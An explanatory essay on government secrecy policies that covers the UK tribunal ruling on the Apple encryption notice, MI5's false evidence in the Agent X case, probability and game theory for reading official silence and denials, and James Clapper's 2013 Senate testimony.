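The judges also found that the government had departed from its own policy. The Home Office told the tribunal that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, and that it had investigated the newspaper reports without identifying a government source. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Office gave no details of these investigations. The judges inferred that the briefings had taken place and that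 ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them. The government could fairly have said that its policy was intact if a single civil servant had leaked the secret without permission, but not if it had approved the briefings itself.

Britain also departed from its refusal to confirm by letting Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, according to a letter to the tribunal from two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson. They wrote that Britain had forbidden Apple to discuss the matter further with Congress.

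Finally, the government had no evidence that earlier disclosures had done harm. In 2025 it had warned that naming the parties would damage national security, but the tribunal named them anyway. Seventeen months later, the Home Office was still relying on a witness statement from the 2025 hearing and produced no assessment that any damage had followed.

The missing assessment is the most telling of these points, because the government was in the best position to supply one. The inference about the briefings is persuasive too, though no source has come forward. Senior figures had described the diplomacy to the same newspaper more than once, and the department would not explain how it had looked for them. Apple's permission to brief American officials is weaker evidence that Britain had given up the secret, since governments often tell allies things that they keep from the public. (Under the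 American acknowledgment test, anonymous briefings would probably have counted for nothing.)

The government's broader worry about other notices is reasonable, but it is less compelling here than it would be for a wiretap on a suspect. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, argued that a notice that can remove an encryption service from millions of people is unlike a live operation. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had written that details of such a scheme would probably become public anyway, and that criminals would not simply switch services when that happened.

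Within a few hours of the ruling, the government moved from refusing to confirm the notice to offering a counter-narrative about it. A spokesperson told the Record that evening that Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In the statement, which Martin quotes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), the spokesperson also said that elected governments and judges, not technology companies' boardrooms, should make such decisions.

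The judges agreed that publishing all the material would damage national security, and postponed deciding which details of the notice they could release. They also wrote two judgments that the public cannot read. Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The tribunal can hear two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public: whether the power reaches interception outside Britain, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. As of 21 November, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

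### MI5 and Agent X

The tribunal was sceptical of the Home Office's evidence partly because of an earlier case, in which MI5 had misled several courts about whether it had followed its own policy. Mr Justice Chamberlain, one of the three judges in the Apple ruling, had also sat on that case.

One case concerned a violent neo-Nazi whom the courts call X. He abused his former girlfriend, known as Beth, and attacked her with a machete. He was also an MI5 agent, meaning an informant. Refusing to confirm information is easiest to defend when it concerns informants, and MI5 maintained that it always refused to confirm or deny who its agents were.

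The BBC journalist Daniel De Simone investigated X, and the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, went to court to stop the broadcast. A 2022 injunction prevented the BBC from identifying X but not from telling the story. A deputy director of MI5, known as Witness A, supported the government's case by stating that the agency had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. But an MI5 officer had told De Simone that X was an agent, as the BBC's *MI5 lied to courts to protect violent neo-Nazi spy* recounts.

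Beth had meanwhile complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that MI5 had violated her human rights by failing to protect her from X. MI5 relied on Witness A's false evidence there too, and again in the High Court when she challenged a June 2024 ruling by the tribunal. Because X's role was still officially secret, Beth could not see key evidence in her case. The tribunal had ruled that it should hear that evidence in closed sessions, without her.

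The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects MI5, had noticed the problem well before then. Its inspectors had read MI5's files on X, which included a record authorising a departure from the policy, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. They concluded that MI5 had disclosed X's role to the BBC, and in February 2023 they sent MI5 a draft of their report. MI5 "robustly asserted" that it had not departed from the policy, according to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*. In December the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, wrote to explain why his office disagreed and to ask for the original documents.

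The courts learned the truth only when De Simone produced his notes and recordings of the conversations. In January 2025 MI5 and the Attorney General accepted that the evidence was false and apologised. MI5 later conceded that it could no longer refuse to confirm X's role.

Two official reviews then cleared MI5 of deliberate misconduct. Scottish Legal News reported that the High Court decided it could not rely on either review because of serious flaws in how the reviewers had worked. The court's judgment of 2 July 2025, *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, led to a new investigation under Leveson. The judges wrote that MI5 had given the impression that the truth had to be "extracted from, not volunteered by" the agency.

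The High Court also set out two principles that the tribunal used against the Home Office sixteen months later. First, judges owe respect to the government's view of national security only as far as they can trust how officials prepared it. Second, a party that relies on non-confirmation must tell the court about any arguable departure from the policy, including whether anyone authorised the departure. The second principle makes it much harder to rely on an uninformative leak inquiry.

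MI5 apologised to Beth in 2026 and paid her compensation to settle her claim. The new investigation, led by Sir John Goldring, reported on 16 July. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) finds "serious and systemic failures" and concludes that MI5 had not obtained proper authorisation to depart from the policy, despite what its own record stated. According to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, the investigation also found that MI5 had missed chances to correct the false account.

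On 3 November the High Court decided against contempt proceedings, which could have punished MI5 or its officers for misleading the judges. The court ruled that such proceedings would not be in the public interest, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026). The police can still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. In *Spies and judges*, Green criticises the decision for failing to hold the agency to account.

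### Who could use the secret

Newspapers reported the Apple notice 21 months before the tribunal confirmed it, and refusing to confirm it helped the government throughout. The press and campaign groups had to stay outside while the government argued for secrecy in March 2025, and part of the September 2026 hearing excluded Apple as well. A barrister appointed to assist the tribunal had to argue on behalf of those excluded. Ministers could also avoid answering questions in Parliament. When a legislator raised the notice in 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, declined to respond, citing "obvious reasons of national security".

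The refusal does not explain all of the delay. The tribunal had planned to hear the case on assumed facts early in 2026, but that plan failed after the circumstances behind Apple's first claim changed.

Beth lost more, because she could not use her knowledge of the agent's identity in court as other claimants would. BBC viewers had known since 2022 that an MI5 agent had abused his girlfriend, but while MI5 refused to confirm X's role, the tribunal could consider Beth's complaint only with much of the evidence hidden from her. Her lawyer, Kate Ellis, said MI5's concession would finally give her a fair trial.

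Privacy International accuses the government of claiming secrecy in court and dropping it when a disclosure is politically useful. Some selective disclosures are easier to defend. A government may need to reassure an ally whose citizens' data is at stake, and telling one reporter in confidence that a man is an informant could conceivably save his life. But since the High Court's 2025 ruling, officials who make such an exception have had to disclose it to the court and then argue that the secret still deserves protection.

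## What people infer from silence and from denial

Governments say that refusing to comment protects a secret only if they do it consistently, and elementary probability supports this claim. It also shows that how much a denial should reassure anyone depends on how often the same official would deny something true.

### How much a reply should change belief

Suppose a newspaper reports, from a leaked document, that a government is running a secret programme, and a reader thinks the report has a 50 percent chance of being true. The government then replies. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

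*odds after the reply = odds before the reply × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if the claim is false)*

A government that refuses to comment on every such story will refuse whether the claim is true or false. Its refusal therefore gives the reader no information about the claim. The chance of a refusal is 100 percent in either case, so the reader multiplies the odds by 1, and a reader who started at 50 percent stays there.

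Now suppose the government always refuses to comment when a claim is true, but refuses only one time in five when it is false, and otherwise denies it. A refusal should then multiply the reader's odds that the claim is true by 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). Out of 100 leaked claims, 50 of them true, this government would refuse to comment on all 50 true ones and 10 of the false ones, so 50 of its 60 refusals, or about 83 percent, would concern true claims. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence that a claim is true, even if its press office uses exactly the same words as the government that always refuses.

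The rule also applies to denials. An official who always denies false claims may deny some true ones too. If the official would deny a true claim only one time in ten, a denial multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.1, which lowers belief from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the official would deny a true claim eight times in ten, a denial lowers belief only to about 44 percent.

Much also depends on how convincing the leak was to begin with. The last column below repeats the calculation for a reader who was already 90 percent sure, perhaps because several newspapers had authenticated the document.

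| How the government behaves | Its reply | Multiply the odds by | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to comment on every claim | Refusal | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Refuses on every true claim and one false claim in five | Refusal | 5 | 83% | 98% |
| Denies every false claim and one true claim in ten | Denial | 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
| Denies every false claim and eight true claims in ten | Denial | 0.8 | 44% | 88% |

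Even a fairly honest official cannot convince a well-informed reader that a strong leak is false, and a denial from an official who routinely denies leaks barely changes that reader's mind. The same reasoning applies when officials claim that leaked documents are forgeries.

A confirmation changes readers' beliefs much more than any of these replies, because officials almost never confirm a damaging secret that is false. If an official would confirm one true claim in ten but only one false claim in a thousand, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 100, which takes a reader from 50 percent sure to 99 percent. This is roughly why the Supreme Court thought an insider's word about the Polish site would matter so much more than newspaper reports. But a confirmation can add at most one percentage point for a reader who is already 99 percent sure, and the tribunal in the Apple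 case thought more or less everyone interested in the encryption notice was already that sure.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The percentages in these examples are invented, because nobody publishes the rate at which a ministry denies true stories. Readers have to guess it from the ministry's record and their opinion of the people in charge. Two people can therefore hear the same denial, reason correctly, and disagree more than they did before. One trusts the government and drops to 9 percent confidence that the story is true, while the other has seen it lie before and stays at 44 percent.

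Readers also have to know that an agency refuses all comment as a policy before they can discount its silence. Someone who doesn't know this may well take the silence as a sign of guilt.

Consistency also costs the government something. A policy of always refusing leaves belief wherever the leak put it, so a government that has done nothing wrong cannot clear itself. The temptation to make an exception is strongest when a story is both false and damaging, and each exception makes the next refusal more informative. An official who usually answers a certain kind of question has the opposite problem, since declining just once may give the secret away. (Clapper, whom a senator asked about surveillance in public in 2013, chose to answer.)

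The wording of a denial matters for the same reason. A minister is about as likely to say there are "no plans" if the leak is broadly right as if it is wrong, so the statement should change people's beliefs very little. In general, the more carefully an official words a denial so that it could still be defended if the leak proved true, the less it should reassure anyone who notices the wording.

### Why silence can look like bad news

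The odds rule takes the government's habits as given. Economists have asked which habits a speaker would choose, knowing that the audience will draw conclusions from them. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded that, under certain conditions, companies and sellers will disclose nearly everything, because the audience will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

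A small game shows how this happens. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants a receiver to guess as high as possible, while the receiver wants to guess correctly. The sender can show the number or stay silent, but cannot lie.

If receivers took silence to mean an average number, they would guess 3. Every sender with a 4 or a 5 would then show their number to get a higher guess. That would leave only 1, 2 and 3 among the silent senders, so receivers would lower their guess to 2, and senders with a 3 would start to show theirs. The hidden numbers would now average 1.5, so senders with a 2 would have a reason to show theirs too. Only senders with a 1 would gain nothing by showing it, and receivers could treat silence as proof of the worst number. Economists call this unravelling.

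It depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and is truthful, and that the receiver knows the sender has seen a number. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, looked for reasons why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, and one of his two theories drops the last assumption. If shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any news, they can't assume that a silent manager is hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this theory and found that it leads to partial disclosure, in which some managers speak and others do not.

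Now imagine the number game with ten senders, five of whom have not seen their numbers and so have nothing to show. The other five hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the holders of 3, 4 and 5 speak. The seven silent senders are then the holders of 1 and 2 and the five who know nothing, whose numbers average 3. The average for all seven is about 2.6, so a sensible receiver will guess that. The holder of the 2 does better by staying silent, and the holder of the 3 does better by speaking, so nobody has a reason to change. Unravelling stops partway because the receiver can't tell silent senders with low numbers from those who have not seen theirs.

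A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, leaves the requester unable to tell whether the agency has an embarrassing file or no file at all.

Dye's argument fits some leaks much better than others. A government may not know on the first day how badly its bombs damaged an underground plant, and its silence then could mean only that. But the Home Office certainly knew whether it had served a notice on Apple, and everyone knew that it did. A better defence of silence in that case is that answering would do harm. Dye set aside "proprietary information", whose release could change the firm's own future earnings, because the reasons for withholding it are obvious. Governments describe most of their secrets in similar terms. If an answer would expose an informant, even a government with nothing shameful to hide will keep quiet, so the audience has no reason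 to assume the worst.

A government may not keep quiet about everything. If it can easily clear itself without endangering anyone, it is in much the same position as the sender with a 5. If it still says nothing, and has no settled policy of silence, readers have reason to be suspicious.

### How people read silence in an experiment

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game for money. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was close. Because everyone knew that the sender always had a number, game theory predicted that receivers would treat silence as a 1.

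Senders behaved partly as the theory predicts, reporting favourable numbers and withholding unfavourable ones. Receivers' guesses and stated beliefs suggested that many were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to do. Their expectations were accurate on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. So senders withheld unfavourable numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too generously.

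This excess of trust appeared when players weren't regularly told how their guesses had compared with the hidden numbers. Newspaper readers are usually in the same position, because after an official declines to comment, the story fades and the truth emerges years later or never. A reporter who has covered the same ministry for a decade has had more chances to learn what its silences mean.

The laboratory results do not show that the public is too trusting of silent governments. In the laboratory, the only reason to stay silent was a low number, so a generous guess was an error. A government may stay silent to protect an informant or because it habitually refuses to comment, so a reader who gives it the benefit of the doubt could be reasoning well. The senders also could not lie, whereas a government can falsely deny a leak. And the receivers had no leaked document to give them their own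 evidence about the number.

### Denials that turn out to be false

The evidence on denials is more direct. *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2021) reports a survey experiment in China about a new policy on car registration. According to Big Think's *Study*, one group read a rumour about the policy, another read the government's denial of the rumour, and a third learned that the government had denied the rumour but that the rumour had later proved true. People who read the denial believed the rumour less than people who had read only the rumour. Those who learned that the rumour was true believed the denial less and were slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration.

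Three weeks later the researchers showed a new rumour and a new denial to that last group and to people who had not taken part before. Those who had seen the earlier denial disproved were much less likely than the newcomers to believe the new one. In terms of the odds rule, they seem to have raised their estimate of how often the government denies true things, which made later denials less persuasive.

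The follow-up provides slightly weaker evidence than the original experiment because it compared returning participants with new recruits, who may have differed in other ways. Car registration is also a low-stakes subject, and people may forgive a lie about a military operation more easily, or resent it more.

Wang and Huang point out that exposure can itself be embarrassing. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, a vice mayor and aide to a senior politician, entered an American consulate, and Chinese security officers then took him away. His city's government announced that he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and the phrase quickly became a joke on the Chinese internet.

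### Whether secrecy makes information more convincing

A refusal to confirm a document doesn't show whether it is accurate, but an official who complains that someone has leaked classified material reveals that it was secret. That alone may make people trust it more. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, proposed that people use secrecy as a rough sign of quality. They gave some sensible reasons for this: secret information is sometimes better, people know from experience that secrets tend to be interesting, and governments act as though their secrets are valuable.

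They tested the idea in three experiments on American foreign policy. Van Boven and Judd described two of them in a newspaper article, which *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes at length. In one, people read two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, which took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers randomly chose which paper to describe as formerly classified. Most people thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

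In the other experiment, everyone read the same 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Some were told that it had been secret until its release under the Freedom of Information Act, and others that it had always been public. Readers who thought it had been secret judged it more useful, important and accurate, and considered the council's decisions wiser.

The effect was small where a figure is available. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports that people in the second of the three experiments rated the quality of secret information at an average of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, against 6.93 for public information. This difference of about half a point was statistically significant but too small to convince a sceptic.

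It is also unclear whether these people were making a mistake. Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's article, objected that favouring secret information is a bias only if public information is more likely to be correct. Kristan Wheaton answered that the participants had judged the same information differently depending on the label. The label could not have improved the memo, but a reader who knows little about fighter jets and Taiwan might reasonably treat it as a hint about who wrote the memo and for whom. A government has less reason to flatter itself when writing for its own officials than when writing for the public.

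In 2013 a majority of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it was acceptable for the NSA to track phone activity to investigate terrorism. The psychologists Van Boven and Judd suggested that the programme's secrecy may have led people to assume that it collected something valuable. This is a guess, because the poll did not compare a secret programme with an open one, and people who fear terrorism have other reasons to support surveillance.

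The experiments are also little help in judging how a government's reply affects a leak. Participants read old, government-released papers on obscure subjects, so they had no reason to wonder whether the papers were genuine. No official refused to confirm the papers or called them false. If the effect carries over to leaks, it might make a leaked report stamped "Top Secret" more convincing, but it might equally help a minister who says that the real evidence is too sensitive to publish.

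People do not seem to favour secrecy in general. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) reports three survey experiments that described American interference abroad and varied whether the government had kept its role secret from the public. Secrecy lowered support for an operation when people did not know how it had turned out. When they did know, the outcome mattered far more than the secrecy, and Americans were willing to back an exposed covert operation as long as it had succeeded.

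This gives officials a reason to leak some good news. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, in which messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages attributed to a source. The anonymous messages led people to infer that the policy was succeeding, regardless of the source's or reader's politics. A government that officially refuses to comment while its officials brief reporters anonymously may therefore win more public support than one that speaks openly, though it may lose that advantage if a court asks who briefed them.

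## False denial: James Clapper's 2013 testimony

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied on 12 March 2013 that the NSA wittingly collected data on millions of Americans. No leak had happened yet when he made the denial. Eighty-five days later, the Guardian published a secret court order that contradicted it.

### Wyden's question

Clapper testified at the Senate Intelligence Committee's yearly public hearing on threats to the country. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2013), shows that the chairman, Dianne Feinstein, began by asking senators to avoid questions with classified answers. A closed session would follow immediately. Clapper said he had serious reservations about taking questions in public because nobody could check his answers for secrets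 beforehand. He said that witnesses who asked to move a subject to the closed session did so "not to evade, but rather to protect" sources and methods.

Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, used his first turn to ask how much evidence an intelligence agency needed before it could electronically track an American's movements, a question he had also asked a year earlier. Shortly before noon, as the public session was ending, he returned to surveillance. He recalled that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had called it "completely false" that the agency had dossiers on millions of people. Wyden said he didn't really know what "dossier" meant in this context, so he asked for a yes or no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions, or hundreds of millions, of Americans".

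"No, sir," Clapper replied. Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper said, "Not wittingly," and added that in some cases the agency might collect such data inadvertently. Wyden said he would send more questions in writing.

Wyden (2013) said in *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans* that he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day in advance so that Clapper could prepare. The office's general counsel, Robert Litt, confirmed this but maintained that Clapper himself had not seen the question. Litt's *Letter published January 3, 2014 in the New York Times* (2014) responded to an editorial that accused Clapper of lying.

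### What the NSA was collecting

The true answer was yes. Since May 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, had allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the main surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Medine (2014) described the programme to a House committee in *Statement of David Medine*. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures. The court renewed its orders about every ninety days, and they covered nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. A record typically gave the date, time and length of a call and the numbers involved, but did not include what the callers said.

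The NSA kept the records in a central database. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then retrieve the numbers in contact with it, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers one step further out. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, a single search would reach more than a million numbers.

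The programme covered the calls of most Americans, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, although two of its five members disagreed with parts of the analysis. A federal appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it that year.

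### How the explanation changed

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published its first story based on Edward Snowden's documents. The story was about a leaked order that required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls every day. Reporters soon compared the order with Clapper's testimony.

Clapper at first stood by his answer. He told the National Journal on 6 June that he had said the NSA "does not voyeuristically pore through U.S. citizens' emails". But *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) points out that he had not mentioned email at the hearing.

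Two days later Clapper told NBC that Wyden's question was like "when are you going to stop beating your wife", which has no safe yes or no answer. He said he had therefore replied in the "most truthful or least most untruthful manner", according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's transcript. Newspapers usually shorten this to "least untruthful". He also said that "collection" had a specific meaning for him. He described the world's communications as a huge library, in which the NSA collected an American's data only when it took a book off the shelf and read it, so storing telephone numbers did not count as collection.

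Clapper's definition predated the interview. ProPublica's *Has the Gov't Lied on Snooping?* quotes Defense Department rules under which information counts as "collected" only once an intelligence employee has received it for use. But Wyden had asked about "any type of data at all", which would be an odd way to ask only about the content of calls. He had chosen those words because he found the NSA's own term, "dossier", unclear.

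In a letter to Feinstein dated 21 June, Clapper (2013) stopped defending the answer, called it "clearly erroneous" and apologised. He said he "simply didn't think of" Section 215 because he had been thinking of Section 702 of another surveillance law, which lets the government collect the content of foreigners' communications and sometimes picks up Americans' messages too. His office released the letter on 2 July, according to Roll Call's *Clapper Apologizes for ‘Erroneous’ Testimony to Congress*.

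Litt went further in 2015, saying it was "perfectly clear" to him that Clapper had "absolutely forgotten the existence of the 215 program", Fox News' *Is NSA phone record collection excessive?* reports. Clapper said on CNN in 2019 that he had made a big mistake but had not lied, according to The Washington Times.

### Lie, mistake or impossible question

People who think Clapper lied point first to these changes. The emptywheel blog post *Obviously Bogus Clapper Exoneration Attempt 4.0* (2014) argues that each new explanation replaced one that had failed. The phrase "least untruthful" is especially damaging because it suggests that Clapper weighed several answers and knowingly picked an untrue one, which he could not have done if he had forgotten the programme. The post also argues that senior officials usually learn of such questions from briefings, so Clapper could have known the question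 was coming without having "seen" it. It adds that Wyden had been writing to him about related matters for months. AEI's *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (2025) still describes the answer as a lie and an attack on democracy.

From the NBC interview onwards, however, Clapper consistently said that he had been thinking about the content of communications. He also argued that his remark about "inadvertent" collection made sense only for Section 702, because nobody collects nearly all of a company's call records by accident. The remark is his best evidence, since he made it before he had anything to explain. Emptywheel replies that the NSA knowingly collects Americans' messages under Section 702, as a predictable result of watching the foreigners they write to. That is true of many of the messages, but the NSA also collects some because it mistakes an American for a foreigner,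 which is inadvertent in the ordinary sense.

Litt also defended the answer as a mistake by arguing that lying would have been irrational, since every member of the committee already knew about the programme. But the hearing was public. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told Contorno that Clapper could not have misled the committee but had misled the American public. Many other members of Congress also learned of the programme only from Snowden, according to the Washington Examiner's *James Clapper avoids charges for ‘clearly erroneous’ surveillance testimony*. An official who wanted to keep the programme secret from the public and those members had an obvious reason to say no.

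Others blame the question. Bob Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, argued that Wyden was at fault for making Clapper choose between lying to Congress and revealing a secret. President Obama said that Clapper should have been more careful but had been "caught between a rock and a hard place". Wyden knew the answer when he asked, and Feinstein had requested that nobody ask such questions. Wyden said in his defense that he was not doing his job if intelligence leaders said one thing in private and another in public. Alexander's remark about dossiers had already misled the public, and Wyden could not correct it without revealing the secret himself.

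Nobody can prove what Clapper was thinking when he said "No, sir". A mistake is possible, especially at the end of a two-hour hearing, though the advance notice and the "least untruthful" remark make it harder to believe. It is much clearer that Clapper and his lawyers knowingly left the false statement in place from mid-March until June. Litt wrote that he and others pointed out the error to Clapper, and that several days after the hearing he told a member of Wyden's staff that Clapper knew his testimony was inaccurate. Wyden's spokesman confirmed the call but said Clapper's office "refused to correct the public record when given the opportunity", according to CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*. In his letter, Clapper told Feinstein that when he makes a mistake, "I correct it", but he corrected this one only after Snowden's leak had led the government to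 declassify the programme.

### What Clapper could have done

Clapper could have declined to answer. He had deferred part of another senator's question, about missile cooperation between Iran and North Korea, to the closed session. Goitein said intelligence officials often do this. Turner objected that viewers, including the country's enemies, would have taken a refusal to mean "Oh yes, but I wish you wouldn't ask the question".

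Turner's objection is stronger than it may look, because Clapper had told Wyden earlier in the hearing that the CIA and the NSA did not track Americans' movements inside the country. After that denial, refusing to discuss another kind of surveillance would have drawn attention to it. He could have avoided this problem by saying from the start that he would not describe in public what the NSA did or did not collect. But even a revealing refusal would have shown only that the NSA held some kind of data on many Americans, not that the data consisted of telephone records, which companies supplied them or which law the government relied on.

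Clapper's staff could have asked Wyden the day before the hearing to drop the question. Wyden told Contorno that he would not have asked it if they had.

After the hearing, Clapper could have withdrawn his false answer without giving the true one. He could have written that his answer was inaccurate and that he would give the committee a full reply in secret. This would have carried some risk, because attentive reporters and foreign intelligence services would have noticed. Litt said that a public correction was impossible because the programme was classified, but he later accepted that a correction should have come right away, according to Fox News.

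The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that the committee became complicit in deceiving the public by publishing an answer its members knew was false. The committee could have warned people not to rely on the hearing record because it contained errors. Senate rules also let it vote to release classified information, though the president can object and send the dispute to the full Senate. Neither Clapper nor the committee apologised on the committee's behalf. When Clapper's letter became public, Feinstein said only that it "speaks for itself" (Chappell, 2013).

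Wyden has since had more success by pressing for declassification, a slower method that doesn't require officials to confirm or deny anything on camera. In April 2026 he told the Senate that a secret court ruling had found serious violations in the use of Section 702, and urged it not to renew the law until Americans could learn about them. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat agreed to ask the government to declassify the ruling within 15 days, according to The Intercept (2026).

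### Why nobody prosecuted him

Three federal laws could apply to a false statement to Congress: the perjury law, an obstruction law and a general law against false statements. A case would ordinarily begin with the committee voting to refer the matter to prosecutors (Verdict, 2013). Here, senators would have had to accuse Clapper of deceiving them about something they already knew.

Prosecutors would also have had to prove that Clapper knew his answer was false when he gave it, so the claimed "misunderstanding" mattered legally as well as politically. Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer, told the Washington Examiner that a conviction was uncertain. He said that perjury law has no special national security defence, but that Clapper could have argued he had not lied because the committee knew the truth.

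Such prosecutions are rare. In *Happy Anniversary To Washington’s “Least Untruthful” Witness*, Turley (2018) cites a 2007 study by P.J. Meitl that found only six convictions. A senior Interior Department official pleaded guilty to lying to senators in 2007, and the baseball player Miguel Tejada pleaded guilty to lying to Congress in 2009. A jury acquitted another player, Roger Clemens, in 2012.

The five-year time limit on charges ran out in March 2018 without the Justice Department bringing a case. When the Examiner asked why, a spokeswoman replied, "No comment or information to be provided." Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer for Snowden, complained that powerful officials could lie to Congress with impunity while the people who exposed the truth faced prison. Her comparison has some force, but it leaves out how hard it would have been to prove what Clapper knew when he testified.

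### Denying what someone can document

Clapper could safely deny the telephone programme only while everyone who could disprove him kept quiet. Denial became riskier in June 2013, because he did not know what else the leaker had. When NBC interviewed him on 8 June, Snowden had not yet revealed his name, and Clapper was already answering questions about a third leak, of a presidential order on cyberattacks. Any new claim he made might have been contradicted by a document he didn't know was missing.

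A false denial can also help cause a leak. Snowden told the German broadcaster NDR in January 2014 that watching Clapper's testimony was a breaking point for him. It can't have been the whole reason, since he first contacted a journalist in December 2012.

American officials had fallen into a similar trap half a century earlier. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane. Officials in Washington assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing near the Turkish border. On 5 May Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, disclosed that his forces had brought down a plane, but he held back his best evidence until the Americans had committed themselves to a story. After the State Department insisted that nobody had deliberately violated Soviet airspace, Khrushchev revealed on 7 May that he had the pilot, Francis Gary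 Powers, alive, along with parts of the plane and its film. The United States had to admit the flight, and President Dwight Eisenhower soon took responsibility for it.

The Signal chat of March 2025 followed a similar course, though apparently nobody planned it. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group on the messaging app Signal in which senior officials were discussing air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. On 24 March Goldberg described the chat in an article but left out the details of the attack. A National Security Council spokesman said that the messages appeared to be authentic, so officials could not easily call them forgeries and instead disputed what they contained. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told reporters that "nobody was texting war plans". The next day, at the same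 annual hearing where Clapper had testified twelve years earlier, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that nobody had shared classified material in the group.

These denials weakened the magazine's reason for withholding the details, since messages that contained no secrets would be safe to publish. The Atlantic published the messages on 26 March. In them, about half an hour before the first jets took off, Hegseth had told the group when the jets would launch and when the first bombs would fall.

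Officials then narrowed their denial, pointing out that the magazine's new headline used "attack plans" rather than "war plans". As with Clapper's library analogy, the argument had moved from what happened to what a word meant. The claim about classification was harder to settle. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Hegseth's information matched material the military had marked as secret, but also that Hegseth had the authority to declassify it. Gabbard's statement may therefore have been legally defensible, but people who heard it were unlikely to guess that the chat contained a timetable for an air raid.

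### Why journalists publish in stages

Reporters who hold many documents rarely publish them all at once, mainly for practical reasons. They have to read the documents, check that they are genuine and find people who can explain them. They also usually ask the government for comment, which gives officials a chance to argue that publishing a particular detail would endanger someone. In December 2013 Alan Rusbridger, then the Guardian's editor, told a British parliamentary committee that his paper had published only about 1 percent of the Snowden files it held.

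Another reason to publish leaks in a series is to hold attention. A single release of thousands of pages produces a few days of news, mostly about the most startling items, whereas a series gives each programme its own story. By February 2014, the disclosures about American surveillance had been coming out "one news story at a time" for eight months, in the words of a profile of Clapper quoted in The Intercept (2014). In the same profile, Clapper conceded that the government should have told Americans about the telephone records.

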